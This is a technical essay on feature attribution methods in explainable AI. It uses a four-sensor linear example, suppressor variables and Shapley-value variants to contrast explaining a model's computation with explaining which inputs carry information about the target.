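# Explaining the model versus explaining the data in feature attribution

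## Two things an attribution score can report

Feature attribution is the most common way of explaining what a machine-learning model does. A feature attribution method assigns a score to each input, or feature, of a trained model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network that uses characteristics such as age and existing illnesses to predict whether patients in critical care will die. Local methods score the inputs for one prediction, so age may get a high score for one patient and a low score for another. Global methods produce one set of scores for the model as a whole. Both kinds of score are usually called "importance".

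A model learns to predict a target, a quantity in the world such as whether a patient dies. The number the model computes is its output, which may be right or wrong. "Importance score" is a loose term that can describe either how much the output depends on an input or how much information the input carries about the target. These can differ even in a linear model with four inputs, though people who read attributions often treat them as the same.

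### A linear model with four inputs

The following example, made for this text, expands a two-channel example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), published in NeuroImage in 2014.

Suppose that a laboratory wants to read a brain signal y from four sensors. There are also three nuisances: a heartbeat d and two sources of noise, e and n. All four quantities are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The sensors record:

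- x1 = y + d (brain signal and heartbeat)
- x2 = d (heartbeat only)
- x3 = y + e (brain signal and noise)
- x4 = n (noise only)

The target is y. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4. In terms of the hidden quantities, that sum is

(w1 + w3)·y + (w1 + w2)·d + w3·e + w4·n.

For the output to equal y, the coefficient of y must be 1 and the other three must be 0. This forces w3 = w4 = 0, and then w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. The best linear model is therefore x1 − x2, the only one that makes no errors.

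The weight vector of a linear model, here (1, −1, 0, 0), is called a filter because it shows how to extract the output from the inputs. It also fully describes functional dependence, which is how editing one input while holding the others fixed changes the output. Adding 1 to x2 alone lowers the output by 1, while adding 1 to x3 alone leaves it unchanged. Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For a linear model, the gradient is the filter, as Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*.

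A person who wants to know which sensors carry information about y has to look at statistical association instead. Two variables are associated when they are not independent, meaning that knowing one changes what to expect of the other. The association is marginal if it holds with no other variable fixed, and conditional if it holds among cases that share the same value of another variable. Sensors x1 and x3 have a marginal association with y because both contain it, while x2 and x4 have no marginal association with y.

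The pattern measures this as the vector of covariances between each input and the model output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, the output is y, with variance 1, so the entries are Cov(y + d, y) = 1, Cov(d, y) = 0, Cov(y + e, y) = 1 and Cov(n, y) = 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0), which shows which inputs contain the extracted signal.

| Input | Content | Filter | Pattern | Does the output depend on it? | Is it informative about the target on its own? |
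|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y + d | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| x2 | d | −1 | 0 | yes | no |
| x3 | y + e | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| x4 | n | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The filter and the pattern agree on x1 and x4. They differ on x2, an uninformative feature that the model uses, and on x3, an informative feature that the model does not use.

### Used but uninformative

Sensor x2 has a weight equal in size and opposite in sign to that of x1, yet x2 alone predicts y no better than guessing. The best linear prediction from x1 alone has a mean squared error of 0.5, because the heartbeat makes up half of that sensor's variance. Subtracting x2 from x1 removes the heartbeat and reduces the error to 0. An input like x2 is called a suppressor. It has no marginal association with the target, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing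 XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, credit the idea to work by Horst in 1941.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure has a baseline that shifts with age, so the same reading can be normal in an old patient and a warning sign in a young one. A model that receives the patient's age can subtract this baseline from the reading, so it predicts better with age than without it and gives age a nonzero weight. A doctor who sees age near the top of a list of important inputs may wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age.

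A suppressor does have a conditional association with the target, so the weight on x2 is not a fitting error. When x1 reads 3, y + d = 3, so a reading of 2 on x2 means that y is 1, and a reading of 4 means that y is −1. Once x1 is fixed, x2 determines y. This is because x1 is a collider, a variable with two causes, and fixing a collider makes its causes associated even if they were independent before. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes suppressors in these terms and points out that models with several inputs use such conditional dependencies to predict more accurately.

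The size of that weight, however, has little to do with the target. If x2 recorded the heartbeat at a tenth of its strength, the model would need a weight of −10 to cancel it. The sensor with no brain signal would then have ten times the weight of the sensor with one, while the pattern would remain (1, 0, 1, 0). In the NeuroImage paper, Haufe and colleagues construct a similar case with two channels and two experimental conditions. The average reading differs between the conditions in only one channel. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, but only by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

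Saying that the model "uses" x2 is also ambiguous. Editing the reading of x2 by hand changes the output, but a stronger heartbeat does not, because it raises x1 and x2 together and leaves their difference the same. So the output depends functionally on x2 but is statistically independent of it. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that cases like this call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". The definition of functional dependence avoids the ambiguity by specifying that one input changes while the others stay fixed, whether or not that combination could occur in the world.

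### Informative but unused

Sensor x3 contains the brain signal as clearly as x1 does, and predicting y from either sensor alone can achieve an error of 0.5. Sensor x3 receives no weight because x1 and x2 together determine y. It is marginally associated with y, but not conditionally associated with it given x1 and x2.

Whether an input gets a weight of zero therefore depends on which other inputs the model has. If the laboratory removes x2, the best linear model becomes (x1 + x3)/3, with a mean squared error of one third. Sensor x3 now has the same weight as x1, although neither x3 nor its relation to the brain signal has changed. The original zero correctly indicated that the model did not use x3, but it was not evidence that x3 records no brain activity.

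*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a comparable example with real data. Using records of 25,535 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, the researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs gave body mass index a score of zero. The version that keeps those correlations gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a score may reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers excluded, although they add that a plain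 correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

### The general formula

The four sensor readings can be written as one vector, and that vector splits into parts:

x = (1, 0, 1, 0)·y + (1, 1, 0, 0)·d + (0, 0, 1, 0)·e + (0, 0, 0, 1)·n.

The signal is the part that varies with the target, (1, 0, 1, 0)·y. The heartbeat part is a distractor because it overlaps with the signal at x1 but does not vary with the target. The noise e is also a distractor, since it overlaps with the signal at x3. No other sensor records e, so the model cannot subtract it and leaves x3 out instead.

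A filter has to respond to the signal and cancel the distractors, and its direction depends mostly on the cancelling. Kindermans and colleagues show this with a two-input model: when the distractor's direction changes, the direction of the weights must change too, even if the signal stays the same. Finding the signal's direction therefore requires knowing not just the weights but also how the inputs vary together in the data.

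The formula in the NeuroImage paper combines the two. Haufe and colleagues begin with what they call a backward model, ŝ = Wᵀx, which computes one or more outputs ŝ from the inputs x. Each column of the matrix W is a filter. They then look for a forward model, x = Aŝ + ε, which runs in the opposite direction and describes the inputs as patterns multiplied by outputs, plus a remainder ε. The remainder must be uncorrelated with the outputs, so that whatever in the inputs varies linearly with the outputs ends up in A. They prove that exactly one matrix meets this condition:

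A = Σx W (Σŝ)⁻¹

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σŝ that of the outputs. The columns of A are the patterns.

For a model with a single output ŷ = wᵀx, and variables with mean zero, the derivation is short. Multiply both sides of x = aŷ + ε by ŷ and take the average over the data. The remainder drops out because it is uncorrelated with ŷ, which leaves Cov(x, ŷ) = a·Var(ŷ). The covariance on the left equals Σx w, so

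a = Σx w / Var(ŷ).

In the four-sensor example, the rows of Σx are (2, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying each row by the filter (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is the pattern found above.

The formula also shows that the distinction can be ignored when the inputs are uncorrelated. Each entry of the pattern is then the corresponding weight multiplied by a positive number, so the two vectors single out the same inputs. They no longer agree when the inputs are correlated. Adding a penalty that pushes weights to zero, as many analysts do in the hope that the remaining inputs are the meaningful ones, does not restore the agreement. The filter in the example already has two zeros among its four weights and still includes the heartbeat sensor.

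The pattern is limited because its formula uses the model's output rather than the target. If a model extracts the signal badly, noise remains in its output, and the inputs that carry this noise appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately the model predicts before interpreting its pattern. The formula covers only linear models, though Kindermans and colleagues later extended the idea to neural networks.

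### Why brain imaging came first

Brain researchers met the problem early because their sensors record overlapping signals and they habitually read weights as maps of brain activity. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp measure the brain's electrical activity. The signals spread through the head, so each electrode picks up many sources at once. For many years, the standard analysis compared each electrode, or each small volume in a brain scan, separately with the experimental condition. Researchers then turned to classifiers that combine all the channels, since these can cancel noise and detect weaker signals. Such a classifier has one weight per channel. Researchers often drew the weights on a picture of the head and took the large ones to show where the brain was active, which Haufe and colleagues call a widespread misconception.

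They contrast two users. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs an accurate output, so the filter is the right tool. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located. A surgeon who relied on classifier weights might remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function (the position of x2 in the example) and overlook tissue that does (the position of x3).

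Real recordings support this. Haufe and colleagues took five minutes of EEG from a resting subject with 59 electrodes and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second. For each component, they tested whether a single source inside the brain could have produced the map on the scalp. The patterns fitted a single source with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98, while the filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources computed from the filters all lay in the outermost areas of the brain. This is good evidence that patterns are the physically meaningful maps in EEG, where the sources add up linearly at the electrodes. It is weaker evidence that patterns are meaningful in data such as hospital records or loan applications, where no known physics connects a hidden signal to the inputs.

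### The dispute

The vector (1, −1, 0, 0) correctly describes how the model computes its output, and (1, 0, 1, 0) correctly describes where the signal appears in the data. Researchers accept both results but disagree about which kind an attribution method should report when someone uses it to explain a model.

Chen and colleagues gave the choice its best-known name, "true to the model" or "true to the data", and argue that the right option depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar choice between two versions of Shapley values. One measures how setting an input to a given value would change the prediction, and the other measures how observing the input's value changes the expected prediction. These versions do not correspond exactly to filter and pattern, because Shapley values that follow the data would still give x2 some credit, since observing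 x2 is informative once x1 is known.

Haufe and his co-authors argue that people use attributions to draw conclusions about the world, so a method should mark an input as important only if it is associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. The filter lacks it, since it scores the heartbeat sensor as highly as the sensor with the brain signal. The opposing view is that an explanation of a model has to describe that model, which rules out the pattern because it gives a full score to a sensor the model ignores and a score of zero to one the model needs for correct predictions.

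## The case for reporting what the output depends on

Suppose the laboratory has too few recordings to fit its model well and ends up with x1 − x2 + 0.5·x4 instead of x1 − x2. Sensor x4 records only noise, so the extra term adds error. Anyone checking the model needs to know that its output depends on x4. A method that scored inputs by their association with the target would hide this fault by giving x4 a zero, since x4 has no such association. The pattern would reveal the fault, because its formula uses the model's output and gives x4 an entry of 0.4. The example therefore counts only against scores tied to the target.

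The basic reason for wanting attributions to report functional dependence is that an explanation of a model has to describe that model, including its errors. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe a false account of how the model reached its result, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case.

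On this view, nobody can check an attribution against the right answers for the task. Labels supplied by people record what a person thinks the model should rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that use such labels, because it should be possible to "interpret incorrect model predictions, just the same as correct ones". They also reject human ratings of explanations, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

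An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more often when it was right, and so do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

### The sensitivity axioms

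Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this position into formal requirements. They did so because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. They consider a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, which is a neutral reference input such as a black image. An attribution gives each input i a score Aᵢ(x, x′). Two of their axioms concern which scores may be zero:

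- Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ only in input i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′) ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity(b): if F does not depend mathematically on input i, then Aᵢ(x, x′) = 0 for every x and x′.

"Does not depend" means that changing input i alone never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs have.

For the model x1 − x2, moving from the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) to the input (0, 1, 0, 0) changes only x2 and lowers the output from 0 to −1, so Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero score for x2. The output never depends on x3, so Sensitivity(b) always requires a score of zero for x3. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), read as scores, breaks both axioms.

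The plain gradient can also violate Sensitivity(a) when the model is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Here the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

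Integrated gradients also satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). In a linear model, each score is the weight times the difference between the input and its baseline. If the four sensors read (3, 2, 1, 0.5), the scores from a baseline of zero are (3, −2, 0, 0), which add up to the model's output of 1.

The axioms do not involve the target or how the inputs vary together in the data. Haufe and colleagues (2026) accept them as meaningful sanity checks but object that they provide no notion of a correct explanation. The objection is fair, because the axioms formalize the view that the function is the thing to explain but are not an argument for it.

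### Setting one input at a time

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) draw such an argument from the study of causation in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Seeing that a variable has a certain value is different from setting it to that value. When we see that x2 reads 2, the heartbeat is strong, so x1 probably reads high as well. When somebody types 2 into the x2 column of the data file, x1 stays as it was. To find the effect of x2 on the output, one has to consider the second case.

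It is easy to change one input to a computer program and leave the rest alone, which is often impossible with variables in medicine or economics. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but a user can change an input without changing the true feature. They regard "the inputs of an algorithm as causes of the output" and stress that this describes only the technical system. In the world, the predicted quantity may well cause the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

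The relevant cause of the output is therefore the input cell that holds the x2 reading, not the heartbeat it measures. The program computes the output only from the input cells, so working out this cell's effect requires no knowledge of hearts or brains. This is a considerable practical advantage, because anyone who can run the model can check a claim about functional dependence, while a claim about the heartbeat requires assumptions about how the data arose.

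The same argument decides which version of the Shapley value to use. To compute a Shapley value, one imagines the inputs becoming known one after another, notes how much the expected output changes when input i becomes known, and averages over all possible orders. At each step, something has to stand in for the inputs that are still unknown. The conditional version takes their values from cases that match the known inputs. The marginal version takes them from the data as a whole, whatever the known inputs are. Janzing and colleagues show that the marginal version corresponds to setting the known cells by hand:

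E[output | do(x_S = v_S)] = E[f(v_S, X_rest)]

Here S is the set of known inputs, v_S are their values, X_rest are the remaining inputs, and "do" marks a value that someone has set.

They illustrate the choice with two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. The model is f(a, b) = a, so it ignores b. When a = b = 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average output. In the conditional version, learning b first reveals a and raises the expected output from ½ to 1, while learning b after a adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives b a credit of ¼, half of the total. In the marginal version, b gets 0 and a gets the full ½.

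Sensor x3 is in the same position as b. Its conditional Shapley value can be nonzero because it contains the brain signal, while its marginal Shapley value is always zero. Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the weight times the input's distance from its mean. The readings (3, 2, 1, 0.5) therefore produce (3, −2, 0, 0) again.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the marginal and conditional versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They report that, over 1,000 runs of each set-up, the marginal version was closer to each input's true contribution. This is weak support, because they defined the true contribution as the input's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value. The experiment can show how far the conditional version departs from that value, but not which version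 a user should want.

Researchers have not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the marginal one as the default in Kernel SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. Both descriptions have a basis in the original work on SHAP, which defined its scores with conditional expectations. It then approximated them by assuming independent inputs, which yields the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the software by bringing it closer to the definition.

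### A stricter standard

Some recent defenders of this position want more than the marginal Shapley value can give. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) take one prediction at a time and look for the smallest sets of inputs that, when fixed at their current values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

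One of their examples has two inputs, again 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, the output is 1.5 if b = 1 and −0.5 if b = 0. When a = b = 1, fixing a guarantees an output of 1, so a is relevant and b is irrelevant. The Shapley values reverse this, with 0 for a and 0.25 for b. The value for a is 0 because learning a before b raises the expected output by 0.25, learning a after b lowers it by 0.25, and the two effects cancel.

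The calculation treats all four combinations of a and b as equally likely, so the inputs are independent, the conditional and marginal versions agree, and choosing the marginal version does not solve this problem. The example does not violate Sensitivity(b), because the function depends on b whenever a = 0. Létoffé and colleagues call an input "irrelevant" when it cannot change this particular prediction, even if the function depends on it elsewhere. They worry that such scores mislead people who make high-stakes decisions, and they propose corrected scores that keep the Shapley averaging but replace the expected output with a quantity based on these guarantees.

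The stricter standard gives the same result for the four-sensor model. x2 is still relevant to every prediction, because fixing x1 alone guarantees nothing about x1 − x2, and x3 is still relevant to none.

### Deletion tests

Most researchers check faithfulness by experiment. In a deletion test, they rank the inputs by score, remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how much the output or the accuracy changes. If the scores are faithful, the change should be large. Removing an input usually means replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average, random values or a blank. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe the reverse test, in which removing the lowest-ranked inputs should change little. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency, the effect of keeping only those inputs.

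Claims of faithfulness are common in the research literature. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what their explanations were meant to achieve. These figures are approximate, because the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The researchers consider faithfulness usually necessary, but not sufficient, for an explanation that claims to reflect a model.

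Chen and colleagues ran a form of deletion test on data from LendingClub, a site where people lend to one another. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and reset up to ten features to their means, one at a time, in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For this type of model, that result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a feature's marginal score is the amount by which the model's log odds change when the feature moves to its mean. The test confirms that marginal scores are the ones to use for changing the model's prediction, but it does not measure whether an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

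The table gives the results of deleting inputs from the four-sensor model by setting them to their mean of 0.

| Deleted inputs | Remaining output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | y | 0 |
| x1 | −d | 2 |
| x2 | y + d | 1 |
| x3 | y | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | −d | 2 |

Deleting single inputs gives results that agree with the sensitivity axioms. Removing x2 does damage, but removing x3 does not. Supporters of functional dependence consider this the right result. Haufe and colleagues (2026) count it as evidence against deletion tests, citing a proof that removing the suppressor lowers accuracy in their two example problems.

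The result is less clear-cut when several inputs are deleted. Once x1 is gone, removing x2 as well reduces the error from 2 to 1, because x2 was there only to cancel part of x1. Deleting two inputs at once would therefore do more damage with the pattern's top pair, x1 and x3, than with the filter's top pair, x1 and x2. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They do not endorse this assumption, and it is false for models that contain suppressors.

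They also expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks or regions of the input space, rather than declaring it faithful or unfaithful because of one counterexample.

### Combinations that never occur

If two inputs are correlated, editing only one of them can produce a combination that never occurs. In the example where a and b are always equal, every edit to just one of them does this. *ExplainerPFN* notes that the marginal approach routinely evaluates such combinations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) puts the objection more strongly for policies, the rules by which a program chooses actions based on the state of its surroundings. It argues that if an edit creates a state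 that cannot exist, the resulting change in behaviour has no interpretation.

Deletion tests have the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that randomly altering the pixels of an image may lower a network's score simply because the network has never seen such an image. They rightly consider this less of a concern for linear models. The weight of −1 on x2 has the same effect at every point, so an edit gives the same answer whether the resulting combination is common or unlikely. But a neural network's behaviour far from the training data may bear little relation to its behaviour on real cases.

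How much this matters depends on whether two models that agree on all real cases count as the same. The models f = a and g = b give identical outputs on all real cases because a and b are always equal there. Marginal Shapley values give all the credit to a in f and to b in g, while conditional values split it equally in both. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind existing tests, that models making the same predictions must have the same explanation. If only real cases count, marginal values fail this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues have a similar axiom, but they call two networks equivalent only if their outputs agree for all inputs, and by that standard f and g are different models. Their outputs would differ if a broken sensor or a typing error made a and b unequal.

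One way to meet the objection is to restrict the edits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a given tolerance. The family may include only changes that training prepared the model for. Replacing a word with a blank qualifies if the model saw text with blanks during training. This restriction makes the test meaningful but limits the method to suitably trained models.

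Conditional Shapley values also avoid impossible cases, but they require an estimate of how the inputs vary together, and errors in that estimate carry over into the scores. They also give credit to unused inputs. The paper on reinforcement learning describes this as a minor drawback, because flexible models tend to use every available input to some degree. If that is right, Sensitivity(b) will seldom apply exactly to a neural network, and the practical requirement is that inputs with little influence get small scores.

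The objection is serious for neural networks with strongly correlated inputs. But it does not support giving x3 a high score, because the output x1 − x2 does not depend on x3 for any combination of readings, possible or impossible.

### Whether a model uses an input it cancels

Haufe and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty. They start from the statistical independence of the output and the suppressor, x2, and argue that in their version of the example, intervening on x2 would leave the output unchanged. This seems to contradict Janzing and colleagues, who say that adding 1 to x2 lowers the output by 1.

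Both statements are correct because they describe different interventions. In Haufe and colleagues' version, the suppressor is one cause of the other input. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) defines an intervention on a variable as setting its value and cutting it off from its usual causes. The variable still has its usual effects, so changing the suppressor also changes the other input, and the model subtracts that change back out.

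In an example from Martin and Haufe, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading, and each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast adds 0.4. The best model therefore subtracts 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake from the reading before judging the risk. If the patient eats 50 more units, the reading rises by 20, the model subtracts 20 more, and the prediction stays the same. If the patient eats the same breakfast but reports 50 fewer units, the model subtracts 20 too little, which is half the effect of diabetes, and the predicted risk rises.

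For the four-sensor model, the possible changes are these:

| Change | x1 | x2 | Output x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds 1 to the x2 cell | same | +1 | −1 |
| A fault in the x2 sensor adds 1 to its reading | same | +1 | −1 |
| The heartbeat rises by 1 | +1 | +1 | same |
| The brain signal rises by 1 | +1 | same | +1 |

The sensor fault is a physical event, yet it changes the output because it affects x2 without affecting x1. The dividing line therefore depends on whether a change happens before or after the heartbeat reaches both sensors, and not exactly on whether it happens in the computer or in the world.

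*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a way to report both results. Its method accounts for the possibility that changing one input changes another, and it separates an input's total effect into direct and indirect parts. In the breakfast example, the extra carbohydrate has an indirect effect through the glucose reading and an equal and opposite direct effect through its own cell, so the total is zero. Separating the effects requires knowing which inputs cause which, which Janzing and colleagues did not need to know.

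Perfect cancellation is a special case. Suppose that x2 also picks up some noise m with variance 1, so that x2 = d + m, and leave x3 aside. The best linear model is then (2·x1 − x2)/3, which equals (2y + d − m)/3. This output is still uncorrelated with x2, because the contributions of d and m to the covariance cancel. The same is true of any linear model fitted by least squares to enough data, because its errors are uncorrelated with each input and its output therefore has the same covariance with x2 as the target has, which is zero. But a rise of 1 in the heartbeat now raises the output by one third, so with an imperfect sensor, the lack of correlation between x2 and the output no longer means that the heartbeat has no effect. Haufe and colleagues concede something similar about their own noisy example, where some interventions can affect the output, though not in ways that follow the target.

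Supporters of functional dependence can therefore conclude that the calculation needs x2, and that a missing, faulty or falsified reading will spoil the prediction. This does not imply that people with stronger heartbeats get different predictions, or that x2 contains any brain signal. Their opponents can conclude that the heartbeat makes no difference to the output when cancellation is perfect, but not that the laboratory can disconnect the sensor.

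If the heartbeat itself disappeared, x1 would equal y, x2 would equal 0, and the output would still be correct. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained on data in which a watermark was balanced across the classes performed equally well on images without the watermark. The paper warns that attribution methods alone cannot distinguish a model that suppresses a watermark from one that relies on it as a shortcut.

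The same ambiguity arises when a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex or race, a case that Haufe and colleagues discuss. The weight proves that the attribute enters the calculation, but it may either favour one group or subtract a group difference that distorts another input, such as a test score. Only data on how the inputs vary together, and with job performance, can distinguish the two.

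## The case for reporting which inputs carry information about the target

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their co-authors think people who read attributions fill the gap left by the hiring example by assuming that an input with a high score has something to do with the target. The group has argued since 2013 that attribution methods should make this assumption safe.

### From a warning to a condition

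The argument began as a warning about classifier weights in brain imaging. In one example from the NeuroImage paper by Haufe and colleagues, a classifier has to detect the brain's response to a stimulus from two readings, one from just before the stimulus and one from just after. The difference between the readings is informative, so the classifier may give large weights to both. Someone who took the weights to show which readings carry the information would conclude that the brain had responded before the stimulus.

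If the classifier x1 − x2 recovers the signal, at least one of the two channels must contain it, but the weights do not show which one. The sign of a weight also does not show whether activity in that channel rises or falls with the experimental condition. Haufe and colleagues call a model's parameters interpretable only if the significant ones all belong to channels whose activity is related to the brain process under study.

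Wilming and colleagues turned this standard into a general condition in *Scrutinizing XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), which appeared in the journal Machine Learning in 2022. They consider any trained model and any method that sorts its inputs into important and unimportant ones. The important inputs must all belong to the set

F_dep = { j : X_j is not independent of Y }

where X_j is an input and Y is the target. The data alone determine this set, and the model plays no part in it. In the four-sensor example, it contains x1 and x3. Wilming and colleagues considered a condition based on causal structure more fundamental, but they chose association because anyone with enough data can test for it.

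The current form of the condition comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, which Haufe and colleagues published in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026. A feature attribution method has the statistical association property (SAP) if, for every input j with score e_j,

e_j indicates importance ⇒ X_j is not independent of Y.

Scores estimated from limited data are rarely exactly zero, so the definition counts only those that differ significantly from zero. Martin and Haufe credit the name to Clark and colleagues.

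The SAP requires every input that a method marks as important to be associated with the target, but it doesn't require the method to mark every associated input as important. A method can therefore give x3 a score of zero because the model ignores it and still have the SAP. A method that gives every input a zero also has the SAP, as does one that ignores the model and lists the inputs that correlate with the target. This is why Haufe and colleagues (2026) call the property necessary but not sufficient. The wording in this literature is sometimes less careful. For example, Wilming and colleagues (2023) write that a feature can be defined as important "if" it is associated with the target, although the formula that follows states only that importance implies association.

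Because the condition is only a one-way implication, it can be combined with a conventional method. *Scrutinizing XAI* suggests keeping only the inputs that are in F_dep and that the conventional method also identifies. For the four-sensor model, the filter identifies x1 and x2, but x2 is not in F_dep, so only x1 is kept.

The association between an input and the target has to be marginal. Wilming and colleagues argue that inputs with only a conditional association are often of little practical interest and need a different interpretation from inputs that are informative on their own. Martin and Haufe use the word "suppressor" more broadly, for any input connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Under this definition, an input can be both informative and a suppressor.

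### Why suppressors make attributions unsafe to read

The argument for the SAP is that people treat a high attribution score as evidence that an input carries information about the target. But popular methods also give high scores to suppressors, so this inference is unreliable even when the method works as designed and the model is the best possible one.

The main support for the first premise is how researchers present their own methods. LIME is a widely used method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour nearby. The paper that introduced it describes a model that predicts flu. LIME highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the prediction. The doctor can decide only by comparing the highlighted symptoms with what doctors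 know about flu, which means treating the scores as claims about the illness. Wilming and colleagues give a similar example from neurology, where researchers typically discuss a highlighted brain region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

These examples make the premise plausible, but they do not show how often users read scores this way. *Scrutinizing XAI* states the premise as a belief about people, and its experiments involve no users.

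The unsafe reading can lead to opposite mistakes. In the blood pressure example, one doctor may wrongly link age to the disease, while another, who knows there is no such link, may conclude that the model is faulty and stop using it. Haufe and colleagues (2026) describe a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis if the method highlights tissue that looks cancerous, and dismisses the model if it highlights something unrelated. In the second case, the radiologist rejects a good model if it uses the unrelated region to correct for lighting or some other nuisance.

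A user who mistakes a suppressor for an informative input may not discover the error through repeated use. The suppressor's role is stable, so a method may highlight it for patient after patient, and the user can take this consistency as confirmation.

### A model with two inputs and correlated noise

The second premise is mathematical, and Wilming and colleagues (2023) proved it for a small model. Its two inputs are written in capitals here to keep them apart from the four sensors:

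X = aZ + H, with a = (1, 0) and Y = Z.

The target Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The two inputs are X1 = Z + H1 and X2 = H2. The noise terms H1 and H2 are jointly normal and independent of Z, with variances s1² and s2² and correlation c. The heartbeat in the four-sensor example was identical in both sensors, so a model could remove it completely. Here the inputs share only part of their noise. The numbers below use the variances from the paper's plots, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5.

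X2 is independent of Z, but it reveals something about the noise in X1. The best estimate of H1 from X2 is k·X2, where

k = Cov(H1, H2) / Var(H2) = c·s1·s2 / s2² = c·s1/s2 ≈ 0.63.

Subtracting this estimate from X1 gives

X1 − 0.63·X2 = Z + (H1 − 0.63·H2).

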